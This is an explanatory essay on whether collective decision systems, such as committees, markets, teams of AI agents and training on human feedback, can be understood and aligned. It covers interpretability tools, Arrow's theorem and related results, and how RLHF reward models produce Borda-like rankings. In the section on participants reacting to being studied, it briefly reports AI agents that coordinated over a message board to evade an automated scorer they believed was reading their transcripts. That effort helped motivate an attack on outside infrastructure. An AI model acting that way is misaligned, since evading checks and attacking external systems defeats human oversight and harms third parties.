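# Whether collective decision systems can be made mechanistically interpretable and aligned with human values at scale

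## What would it mean to understand and align a group's decision?

A collective decision system turns the views or actions of many participants into one outcome. Elections and markets are familiar examples. Newer ones include online platforms that rank posts by users' ratings, methods that pool people's judgements to train AI models, and teams of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. Researchers have begun to ask why these systems produce the outcomes they do and whether those outcomes serve the people they affect, as they already ask about single AI models.

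In a hypothetical town committee, Ada, Ben, Carla, Dev and Emil must choose whether to fund a clinic or a bridge. Their initial preferences are the inputs. They talk before they vote, and this discussion is the channel through which they influence one another. The aggregation rule, the function that maps many individual inputs to one result, is simple majority. The outcome is the funded project. The members will see how it turns out, and that feedback will influence their next vote.

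Larger systems have the same parts, but their participants see much less of the whole. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that buyers and producers need to know only a price, which compresses a vast amount of detail about the economy. Elections compress opinion in a related way. This compression makes the systems usable but hard to explain, because a price or vote count leaves out the reasons behind it.

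The idea that people could re-engineer such systems has several recent sources. The founding paper of the Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology, described markets and democracies as systems that people made and can remake. It called for better ways to find out what groups value and for institutions able to act on the answer. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) classed governments, firms and AI models together as "alignment systems", which have to sense what people want, identify possible actions, predict their effects, assess those effects against what people want, and execute the best action. The economist Glen Weyl goes further, holding that markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities already are superintelligences, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says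 Superintelligence Is Already Here* (2025). The abstract of his talk at the Berkman Klein Center, *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, proposes applying structures such as neural networks to the design of institutions. Work on groups of AI agents in 2025 and 2026 raised the newer question of whether the tools for explaining neural networks can be applied there too.

### Three levels of understanding

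Suppose the committee votes 4–1 for the bridge, with Emil against. The minutes record the majority rule and all five votes, so anyone can redo the count. We call this level of understanding a public rule.

Even a public voting rule doesn't show how much each member influenced the result. The bridge would still have won if any one ballot had changed, so no single ballot was decisive. But the members discussed the choice before voting. Suppose only Ada and Ben favoured the bridge beforehand, and Carla and Dev changed sides after Ada spoke first and Emil second. To trace Ada's influence, someone could rerun the meeting with her silent but still voting. If the clinic then won 3–2, Ada's speech changed two votes and flipped the result.

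Even that fits two different explanations. Perhaps Carla and Dev go along with whoever opens the discussion. Or perhaps Ada changed their minds by reporting that the clinic's site floods, a fact from her part of the project file. Under both explanations, the bridge wins 4–1 when Ada speaks and the clinic wins 3–2 when she does not. The explanations predict different votes if Emil opens and Ada speaks after him. The clinic then wins 3–2 if Carla and Dev defer to the opener, but the bridge still wins 4–1 if the flood risk persuaded them.

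Someone who cannot say which of these would happen lacks causal understanding, which means knowing the process well enough to predict what a change would do. To that person, the committee's decision is opaque even though its rule is public. This matters for any reform, because rotating the opening speaker helps against deference but does nothing about a fact that only one member has read. Both explanations are plausible. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study of AI agents that each see one fragment of a hidden flag, cites older models of herding, in which signals from the group override private evidence, and older experiments in which groups under-use information that only individual members hold.

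### Inside a single model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand a neural network causally. A network that produces text turns its input into lists of numbers, recomputes those lists layer after layer, and uses the last one to predict the next word. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone with the model can read every activation and every weight (a number set in training). In the committee's terms, the rule is entirely public, but this explains very little because developers specify only how the model learns, and what it learns is left to training.

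The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates behavioural study, which compares inputs with outputs on a finite set of tests, from mechanistic study, which examines the computation in between. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies the main mechanistic tools to a small case. An open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received live web pages, each with a list of valid actions. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model picked something not on the list, often a search box that the page did not have.

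A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Aghzal and colleagues trained one on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It predicted whether the upcoming action would be an invented one with an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The activations therefore contained information about whether the action would be invented, but this doesn't show that the model used it. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can pick up a leftover from earlier processing, or something that merely correlates with the property.

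To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the model's activations. Steering replaces the activations *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs, where *v* is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. This is good evidence that the direction plays a causal role, but the effect is fragile, since a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of it.

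Patching replaces one part of the computation with its value from another run and leaves the rest to proceed as normal. Its measure is a subtraction:

effect of a part = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with the part replaced)

Here *M* is any score of the output, such as the probability of a certain answer. In the standard example, replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes a model's answer from Paris to Rome. Rerunning the committee with Ada silent was the same calculation, where *M* was the number of votes for the bridge and the result was 4 − 2 = 2.

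Patching gave a less clear result in the web agent. Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the list of actions and then restored the model's internal state, which recovered up to 0.36 of the probability of the word "Search". The same procedure on the task description recovered less than 0.02. The list clearly matters, but the experiment did not show which property of the list causes the model's error, just as an observer might know that Ada's speech flipped the vote without knowing why.

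When researchers do work out a process, they usually describe it as a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, one component copies information about each symbol to the position after it, and a later component uses this to find what followed B the first time, so the model predicts C. Few circuits explain a behaviour this neatly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and redundant pathways often account for part of the rest. Researchers can therefore inspect every number in a model and still only partly understand what causes its behaviour.

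### From neurons to agents

Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, set out an agenda for using these tools on groups. They reasoned that ethical tests of isolated models may not transfer to models that interact, and proposed measuring single agents, their interactions and the whole system. Pavlova and Tanaka then explicitly compared agents to neurons, the group's organisation to circuits, and beliefs and messages to activations.

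| In a neural network | In a group | In the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Agent or person | Carla |
| Circuit | Who hears whom, and when | The speaking order |
| Activation | Beliefs and messages | Carla's leaning after Ada's speech |
| Patching | Replace one member's evidence or message and rerun | Give Emil the page about the flood risk |

The analogy suggests experiments that people might not otherwise think to run. For instance, *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures how much individual communication links between agents contribute to a team's success, which existing methods for designing such teams mostly don't explain.

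The comparison between a group and a neural network may fail in several places. Unlike a neuron, Emil has a stake in the result, and he can keep a fact to himself or vote tactically. His messages are therefore an unreliable guide to his beliefs, whereas a network's activations are the actual numbers it computes with.

Participants also react to being studied. Carla may stop deferring once she hears that a researcher is counting how often she does it. AI agents can also react to the belief that they are being watched, even when it is false. Pavlova and Tanaka recount a 2026 incident in which a few OpenAI agents wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. The belief spread over a message board, and the effort to evade this imaginary check helped motivate an attack on outside infrastructure.

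Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, and Pavlova and Tanaka credit this joint optimisation with producing the internal structures that researchers can locate and patch. Committee members form their habits separately, and most AI agents that work together were trained separately. When links between agents form without joint optimisation, a statistical description of the population may work better than tracing individuals. Some designs remove this difference. *NeuroMAS* (2026) arranges language-model agents in layers, with each agent receiving messages from every agent in the previous layer, and trains them jointly.

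A more practical problem is that changing one remark in a conversation may change every later remark. Aghzal and colleagues encountered this problem with a single agent. When they deleted the action it had chosen, hoping to create a matched failure, the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs differed too much to compare. The problem is worse with people, because nobody can rerun a meeting with members who have forgotten the first one.

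Interventions on groups can still be meaningful, but an explanation found in one meeting may fail in the next. It seems safer to use the analogy to suggest experiments than to claim that groups work like networks.

### Three meanings of scale

"At scale" can mean more participants, more options or faster decisions, and a method that works for one may be useless for another. In a national referendum, millions of people have months to choose between two options, while a group of five AI agents may have to sort through thousands of proposed code changes quickly.

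Adding participants strains communication first. Five people form 10 pairs, and 500 people form 124,750. Konya and colleagues observe that in a group of about ten, everyone can hear and respond to everyone else's view, but in a group of a few hundred this would take too long to be practical. They think this is why small bodies of representatives have usually done the deliberating.

Collecting people's preferences gets harder as the number of options grows. Two projects need only one comparison, but ten allow 45 pairwise comparisons and more than 3.6 million possible rankings. The problem gets much worse when participants can add their own options. Konya and colleagues imagine a table with a row for every person and a column for every statement about a desirable future, where each person contributes one statement. If judging a statement took ten seconds and everyone did nothing else for a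 year, they would fill in 0.04% of the table.

Decisions are harder to oversee when they are made quickly. A legislature passes a few policies at a time, but a powerful AI agent might take millions of actions a minute. A person needs a few seconds to consider even pressing a button, so people cannot vote on decisions made at that rate. At most they can set the rules beforehand, and someone then has to know what those rules will do in cases nobody foresaw.

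### An aligned group and aligned members

A member of a group is aligned when that member's aims and conduct serve the values of the people the group is there for. A group's decision is aligned when its outcome serves those values. Either can occur without the other. Suppose all five committee members sincerely want what is best for the town, and the clinic is the best project, but Carla and Dev defer to Ada's mistaken opening speech and the town gets the wrong project. Conversely, members who each care only about their own district might bargain their way to a sound result if the rules force them to.

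Much of the 2026 work on AI agents starts from this separation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) holds that the alignment of a population of agents will depend on the institutions governing their interactions as well as on the individual models, and that institutions can make a group more capable without directing it toward desirable goals. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues for "institutional alignment", modeled on courtrooms and markets, which rely more on roles and norms than on individual virtue. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, because a well-behaved model in a badly designed market can still do harm.

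All of these proposals need some account of what "the values of the people" are when the people disagree. If half the town wants the clinic and half wants the bridge, checking the outcome against their values requires another aggregation rule to combine those values. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme requires such a rule, and they take no firm position on which one is right. Impossibility theorems in social choice theory, the mathematical study of these rules, give reason to doubt that any single choice will satisfy everyone.

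## Can a group have one coherent objective?

Checking whether a decision serves a group's values would be much easier if someone could combine the members' values into a single ranking of the options. One person can usually rank the options, but social choice theorists have known since the eighteenth century that a group sometimes cannot, even when every member is clear-headed and honest.

### Majorities that go in a circle

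Suppose the town committee adds a library to its options, and only Ada, Ben and Carla vote. Their rankings form a preference profile, a list of every participant's preferences over the options.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Clinic | Bridge | Library |
| Ben | Bridge | Library | Clinic |
| Carla | Library | Clinic | Bridge |

The clinic beats the bridge 2–1, with Ada and Carla in favour. The bridge beats the library 2–1, with Ada and Ben in favour. The library beats the clinic 2–1, with Ben and Carla in favour. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each member has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet published this observation in 1785.

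Because of this cycle, whoever sets the agenda can decide the result. If the committee compares the clinic with the bridge and then compares the winner with the library, the library wins. If it starts with the bridge and the library, the clinic wins, and if it starts with the library and the clinic, the bridge wins. Whatever the committee builds, two of its three members would have preferred some other project.

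Three voters with six possible rankings each can form 216 profiles, and 12 of those produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, this share grows with the number of voters and options, so cycles should be common in large electorates if every profile is equally likely. Real preferences are not spread that evenly, and even small departures from an equal spread can make cycles much rarer.

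### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps majority voting on pairs is just a bad rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better. He considered rules that turn everyone's rankings into a group ranking, and he set five conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings the members turn out to have.
- It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
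- If everyone prefers the clinic to the bridge, so does the group.
- The group's ordering of the clinic and the bridge depends only on how each member orders those two, and not on where anyone puts the library. This is the independence condition.
- There is no dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Arrow proved that with at least two members and at least three options, no rule meets all five.

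The reason is easiest to see with three members. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, checked every candidate rule for that case. Independence means that the rule decides between two options by looking only at which members prefer which one. If all three members agree, the group agrees with them. Otherwise, one member disagrees with the other two. D'Antoni shows that the rule must also treat every pair of options in the same way, so a rule is fully described by whether the group sides with Ada when she is the one who disagrees, and likewise for Ben and Carla. Each of these three questions has a yes or no answer, which leaves eight rules.

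If nobody wins alone, the rule is majority rule, which cycles. If each voter wins alone, the group always sides with the minority, and the ballots in the table produce a cycle in the opposite direction. If only Ada wins alone, she gets her way with or without an ally, so she is a dictator. The same is true of Ben or Carla if only he or she wins alone.

Under each of the remaining three rules, two members, say Ben and Carla, each win even when the other two disagree. Suppose that everyone prefers the library to the clinic, only Carla prefers the clinic to the bridge, and only Ben prefers the bridge to the library. The group then ranks the library above the clinic, the clinic above the bridge and the bridge above the library. This is another cycle, which eliminates these three rules and leaves only the three dictatorships.

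Six members would leave more than two billion rules to check, so D'Antoni's general proof starts instead from a smallest set of members who can win against everyone else. If that set is one person who is not a dictator, some set without that person can also win, which allows a cycle like the last one. If the set has several members, it can be split into two parts. Neither part can win alone, so for each part, everyone outside it can win together. If one part has Ada's ranking, the other has Carla's and everyone else has Ben's, Condorcet's cycle returns.

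*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) identifies the dictator directly. It starts with one option at the bottom of every ballot, then moves it to the top of one ballot at a time. At some point a single member's change lifts the option from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top, and that member is the dictator.

Arrow ruled out only methods that use rankings alone, always return a group ranking, and meet the other conditions for every possible profile. Groups can still make decisions, and many profiles cause no trouble. The political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That follows only if all five conditions are essential, and most voting methods that ask for rankings already violate independence.

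### Why people may not answer honestly

The Borda rule is one of those methods. It scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the other options. With four options, this is equivalent to giving four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last.

Suppose Ada ranks the clinic first, then the bridge, the library and the swimming pool. Ben and Carla agree with her except that they put the bridge ahead of the clinic. The bridge wins with 11 points to the clinic's 10. But if Ada moves the bridge to the bottom of her ballot, it drops to 9 points and the clinic wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that he intended his scheme for honest people. Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had recommended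 such voting centuries earlier, wanted voters to swear an oath first.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking, under any rule that accepts all rankings, picks exactly one winner and gives at least three options a way to win. The only exceptions are dictatorships, in which one voter's ranking always determines the winner.

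So a ballot is partly evidence about someone's values and partly a strategic choice. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, points out that people who compare AI models' answers for training may also answer strategically if they think certain patterns will benefit them. Even shared goals do not guarantee honesty. Jurors who all want the correct verdict can sometimes do better by voting against their own view, because a vote matters only when the other votes leave the result open, and the result being open is itself evidence about the case.

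The theorem does not show how often people will lie. Ada had to know how Ben and Carla would vote and work out which false ballot would help. Few voters in a large election know that much. For some rules, finding a useful lie is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. These obstacles probably offer less protection against AI agents, which can try out many false ballots before submitting one.

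### Ways around the two theorems

Both theorems assume that people might hold any rankings, but preferences often have more structure. Suppose the committee has settled on a clinic and must now choose its size. Carla wants a small one, Ben a medium one and Ada a large one, and each likes a size less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called "single-peaked". Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they cannot produce a majority cycle when the number of voters is odd. The median voter's favourite, here the medium clinic, beats every alternative.

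Choosing the median favourite also gives people no reason to lie about what they want. Ada gains nothing by asking for an even larger clinic, because Ben would still be in the middle. If she asked for a small one, the group would choose a small one, which is further from what she wants.

The members in this example disagree about the answer but agree on what the question is about. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List 2002) calls agreement about the answer substantive and agreement about the question meta-level. Discussion might produce meta-level agreement. Experiments that polled people before and after they deliberated are consistent with this, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls for more evidence. It's less clear how discussion would lead people to place a clinic, a bridge and a library on one line when they care about health, transport and cost at the same time.

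A group could also collect ratings. Each member might grade every project from A to E, and the group could rank the projects by median grade. A project graded A, B, B, E and E would get a B. With an odd number of voters, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting.

But the grades have to mean the same thing to everyone. If Ada gives an A to anything tolerable and Ben saves it for something superb, we learn little by comparing their grades. When standards can differ widely, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies again. Members who care more about which project wins than about grading accurately still have reason to exaggerate.

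Another option is a lottery, in which the committee draws one ballot at random and follows it. Nobody gains by lying, since a ballot has no effect unless it is drawn. In Condorcet's cycle, this gives each project a one-in-three chance without treating any of them as the group's favourite. Gibbard showed in 1977 that with three or more options, such draws are the only rules under which nobody ever gains by lying and the group never chooses an option that everyone likes less than another. But they also give a 1% chance of winning to a project that 1% of voters rank first and everyone else dreads. That might be acceptable for low-stakes decisions, but it's a poor way to set safety rules for a powerful AI system.

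### When a group contradicts its own reasons

Groups often have to give reasons as well as pick an option. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract forbade an action (P) and whether the defendant did it (Q). The defendant is liable if and only if both are true.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
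| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that the contract forbade the action, that the defendant did it, and that the defendant is not liable. Legal scholars called a version of this case the doctrinal paradox and asked whether a court should vote on the issues or on the verdict. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the wider problem of inconsistent majority judgements the "discursive dilemma". In *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, Mongin (2012) insists on treating the two problems separately.

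Condorcet's cycle has the same structure. Let P be "the clinic is better than the bridge", Q be "the bridge is better than the library", and the conclusion be "the clinic is better than the library". Ada, Carla and Ben then vote as Judges 1, 2 and 3 do.

In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can meet four conditions at once when the agenda contains two independent propositions and a compound such as "P and Q". The conditions are that the rule accepts any consistent judgements from the members, returns a consistent and complete set of judgements, treats the members equally, and decides every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

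Their best-known remedy drops the last condition. The group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them. The court accepts P and Q, so it finds the defendant liable, and anyone can follow its reasoning. But two of the three judges think the verdict is wrong. With three premises the result can be worse, because each judge might reject a different one. Every premise then passes 2–1, and the court adopts a conclusion that all of its members reject.

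Voting on premises also gives judges a new reason to lie. Judge 2 can block the liability verdict by voting against P, despite believing P. Someone also has to decide which propositions count as premises, and that choice may settle the case.

The dilemma also makes the court's decisions harder to explain. If the court votes directly on liability, someone who knows only the majority's views on P and Q will predict the wrong verdict. Those views accurately summarize what most judges think about each issue, but they do not produce the verdict.

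### Adding up people's welfare

Arrow used only rankings because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi instead used people's preferences over risky prospects, such as a 70% chance of a clinic and a 30% chance of nothing.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three assumptions. Each member ranks such lotteries by expected utility, which means attaching a number to every outcome and averaging those numbers according to their probabilities. The group ranks lotteries in the same way, with numbers of its own. And the group respects unanimity, so it is indifferent between two lotteries if every member is, and prefers one if every member does. It follows that, apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking, the group's utility for any outcome *x* is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

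*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

The proof depends on averages. Unanimity means that the group's utility for a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities. A coin flip between two lotteries gives each member the average of their expected utilities for the two, and the same must be true of the group. Apart from the constant, only a weighted sum of the members' utilities meets this requirement.

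The theorem does not supply the weights, so it does not prove that groups should maximise total welfare. Suppose Ada's utility is 1 for the clinic and 0 for the bridge, and Ben's is the reverse. With equal weights, the projects tie. But these scales have no natural unit, so 10 and 0 describe Ada's choices equally well, and with those numbers equal weights favour the clinic. To set the weights, someone has to decide how Ada's gain compares with Ben's loss.

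Other ways of combining welfare need different comparisons. Ranking outcomes by how well the worst-off person does requires comparing people's levels of welfare, but not the size of their gains. Counting the people below a poverty line requires only comparing each person with that line. Amartya Sen showed that measuring each person's welfare more precisely does not by itself escape Arrow's result, so some such comparison is unavoidable.

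One simple fix is to score everyone's best option as 1 and their worst as 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this approach because it treats someone who is happy with cheap food and someone who is satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets their favourite meal. A town using these scores could therefore have a reason to spend more on the person with expensive tastes, which seems hard to justify.

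Another criticism, from Sen and John Weymark, is that Harsanyi's sum may not measure welfare, because numbers describing how people choose between risks may not measure how well their lives go. Peter Diamond attacked the assumption that the group should rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose Ada and Ben both need the only dose of a medicine and would benefit equally. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula gives the same score to handing Ada the dose and to tossing a coin for it, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender can reply that the fairness of the process should count as part of the outcome, but outcomes then become much harder to describe and score.

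### Disagreement about facts as well as values

Harsanyi's lotteries have known odds, but members of a real group often disagree about the odds. Suppose each member maximises expected utility using their own beliefs and values, and the group tries to do the same using one shared set of beliefs and values. In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin proved that if the members' beliefs and values are both sufficiently varied, the group can respect unanimous preferences only by copying one member. Under a slightly stronger unanimity condition, copying one member doesn't work either.

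A group can add up its members' utilities if they share the same beliefs, or average their beliefs if they share the same values, but doing both can go wrong when people differ in both. Suppose two men are considering a duel, and each thinks he has an 80% chance of winning. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −2 to losing and 0 to not fighting. Each therefore expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from fighting, so both want to fight. But one will win and the other will lose, so their utilities will add up to −1 whatever the true odds are. A group that adds their utilities with equal weights therefore has to oppose a duel that both men want.

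The usual reply is that this unanimity is spurious, because the men agree only by holding beliefs that cannot both be right. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argued in 2004 that a group need only respect unanimous preferences that do not rest on conflicting beliefs. The group can then both average its members' beliefs and sum their utilities. This seems right for the duel but is more worrying as a general principle, because it gives whoever sets the group's official beliefs a reason to overrule a choice that every member supports.

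Another drawback of averaging beliefs is that when all the members learn the same fact, averaging their updated beliefs usually gives a different result from updating their average belief. Geometric averaging, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, can avoid this, but it makes the group's belief in a proposition depend on more than the members' beliefs in that proposition.

### Is a fair procedure enough?

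The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was asking groups to be rational in the way that individuals are. Because a committee is not a single person, if fair votes lead it to prefer the clinic to the bridge, the bridge to the library and the library to the clinic, that cycle may not be a failure.

This view is strongest when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that works for every possible combination of votes, treats voters equally, treats the options equally and responds positively to changes in votes, so that one switched vote breaks a tie. None of these conditions is about whether the outcome is good.

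Arrow argued that a coherent ranking stops the result from depending on the path taken to it, as it did when the order of votes decided between the clinic, the bridge and the library. Charles Plott later showed that a requirement slightly weaker than a full ranking is enough to prevent this. But Gibbard found that any rule that meets this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions still gives every member of some fixed group a veto. If that group is the whole town, any one resident can prevent the town from preferring anything to that resident's favourite.

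People also value procedures for their own sake. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) distinguishes demands on a rule from demands on a particular result. Someone might insist that the rule never choose a project when everyone prefers another. A bad rule could avoid doing so once by luck, but that would not satisfy this person. Asking people only to rank outcomes would miss this concern.

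When a group can divide or repeat a decision, it can give each side a share of the results. Suppose 60% of a town wants health projects, 40% wants transport projects, and there is money for ten projects. Separate majority votes could fund ten health projects, whereas a proportional rule would fund six health projects and four transport projects. Nobody has to establish which kind the town as a whole prefers. Sharing doesn't help with a single bridge or a yes-or-no rule about what an AI system may do.

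For a committee that can meet again and revise its decisions, a fair procedure may well be enough. It is less clear how the procedural view applies to an AI model that answers millions of people between votes. Developers who train a model on people's comparisons of answers usually need one score for every possible answer, so they must choose a way to combine those comparisons, even if they don't think of it as voting. Under idealised assumptions, one common training method favours the answers with the highest Borda scores, according to Stanford's chapter.

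## Which collective objective does training on human feedback choose?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) favours answers with high Borda scores. Developers use it to turn a language model that continues text into one that gives answers people like. Raters first see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually another neural network, to give every answer a score that predicts those picks. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score well.

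Many opinions become one objective in the second step. The usual formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising a total, called the Bradley–Terry loss, to which each comparison adds

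log(1 + exp(−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))))

A comparison adds almost nothing when the chosen answer is far ahead and a lot when it is far behind.

In the last step, training rewards the language model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β gives the scores more influence over the final probabilities.

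### Disagreement as noise

The formula has one score per answer and no term for who is rating. If 60% of raters pick A and 40% pick B, the formula treats them all as sharing the same scores but sometimes picking the lower-scored answer, most often when the two scores are close. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of this field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that this makes raters interchangeable and treats their conflicts as noisy readings of a common truth.

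Treating disagreement between raters as error is reasonable when they are judging which of two summaries is more accurate. It makes less sense when they disagree about whether a chatbot should mock a religion, because neither side has made a mistake. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that training on such data combines preferences in an opaque and possibly flawed way. They wanted developers to treat it as a voting problem and ask who gives feedback, by what criteria, and how the answers are combined.

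### Why the highest Borda score wins

Suppose the developer knows, for one prompt, exactly what share of raters prefers each answer to each other answer, and the reward model can give every answer any score. Then the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss rank the answers by Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers in the pool.

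Suppose three raters hold A over B over C, and two hold B over C over A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Mean win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

A beats B by 3 to 2 and beats C by the same margin, but B gets the highest reward. (Only differences between rewards matter, so the table sets C's to zero.)

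In the survey's proof, the derivative of the loss with respect to B's score is zero at the minimum, because otherwise a small change to the score would lower the loss. That derivative is proportional to the gap between B's predicted and actual mean win rates, so the two rates must be equal. In the example, the fitted scores predict that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time. The true figures are 40% and 100%, but the predicted and true rates both average 70%.

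For the second step, imagine entering an answer with score *t* against the whole pool. Its predicted mean win rate, *f*(*t*), rises with *t*, because a higher score raises the chance of beating every opponent. By the first step, B's actual mean win rate is *f*(*r*(B)) and A's is *f*(*r*(A)). Since *f* only ever rises, the answer with the higher mean win rate must have the higher score. (Here each answer also meets itself and ties, which leaves the order unchanged.)

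The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the first step in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson and colleagues (2009) with the theorem in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating it for RLHF.

The reward model predicts that most raters prefer B to A, although most prefer A to B. Even a billion comparisons would not correct this error, because no single set of scores fits these five people's preferences. The last step of training then widens the gap between B and A. If the original language model gave the three answers equally often, B's share rises from a third to 51% with β = 1 and to 95% with β = 10.

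B may be a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last, while two of the five raters rank A last. Borda scores favour broadly acceptable answers, which many people would want from a chatbot that serves everyone, though critics complain that they favour bland options over distinctive ones. The more serious problem is that if the developer removes C, A beats B 3 to 2. This violates Arrow's independence condition, and in RLHF the pool of answers usually depends on what a language model happened to generate.

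### Near-duplicate answers

In the example, C comes immediately after B in every ranking, as a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B would. Adding C moves the highest reward from A to B. Language models often produce such variants, because their answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas.

Even adding an exact copy of an option can change which one wins. In the town committee's cycle, the clinic beat the bridge, the bridge beat the library and the library beat the clinic, each by 2 to 1, so all three have a mean win rate of one half. If someone lists the clinic twice, the library beats two opponents and its mean win rate rises to 5/9, while the bridge loses to two and falls to 4/9, so the library wins.

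Other rules have different weaknesses. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the group counts only first choices and someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, its supporters may split evenly between the floors, letting the Indian restaurant win with 48%.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard RLHF is not robust to near-duplicates and proposed a fix. They place every answer at a point in a space where similar texts are close together. Each answer's weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other answer, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their example, three answers at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third gives the pair weights of 0.395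 and 0.025 and barely changes the weights of the other two. In the committee's cycle, halving the weight of each clinic restores the tie.

They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, art came first. The weighted version gave roughly the same rewards both times. Duplicates can therefore reverse a result, but a test with simulated raters and a single prompt provides little evidence of how often they do.

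The repair protects the result from accidents of sampling and from anyone who floods the pool with paraphrases, but it gives power to whoever chooses the measure of similarity. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close together by such a measure, even though people would not want to treat them as copies.

### Majority-voted labels

Many developers collect several ratings of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. A narrow majority then counts as much as a unanimous one, so the reward ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes. This is called the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none, so A gets the highest reward.

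Copeland follows majority preferences, but it counts a 51–49 win the same as a unanimous one. It also doesn't solve the duplicate problem, since the library still gains from beating two clinics.

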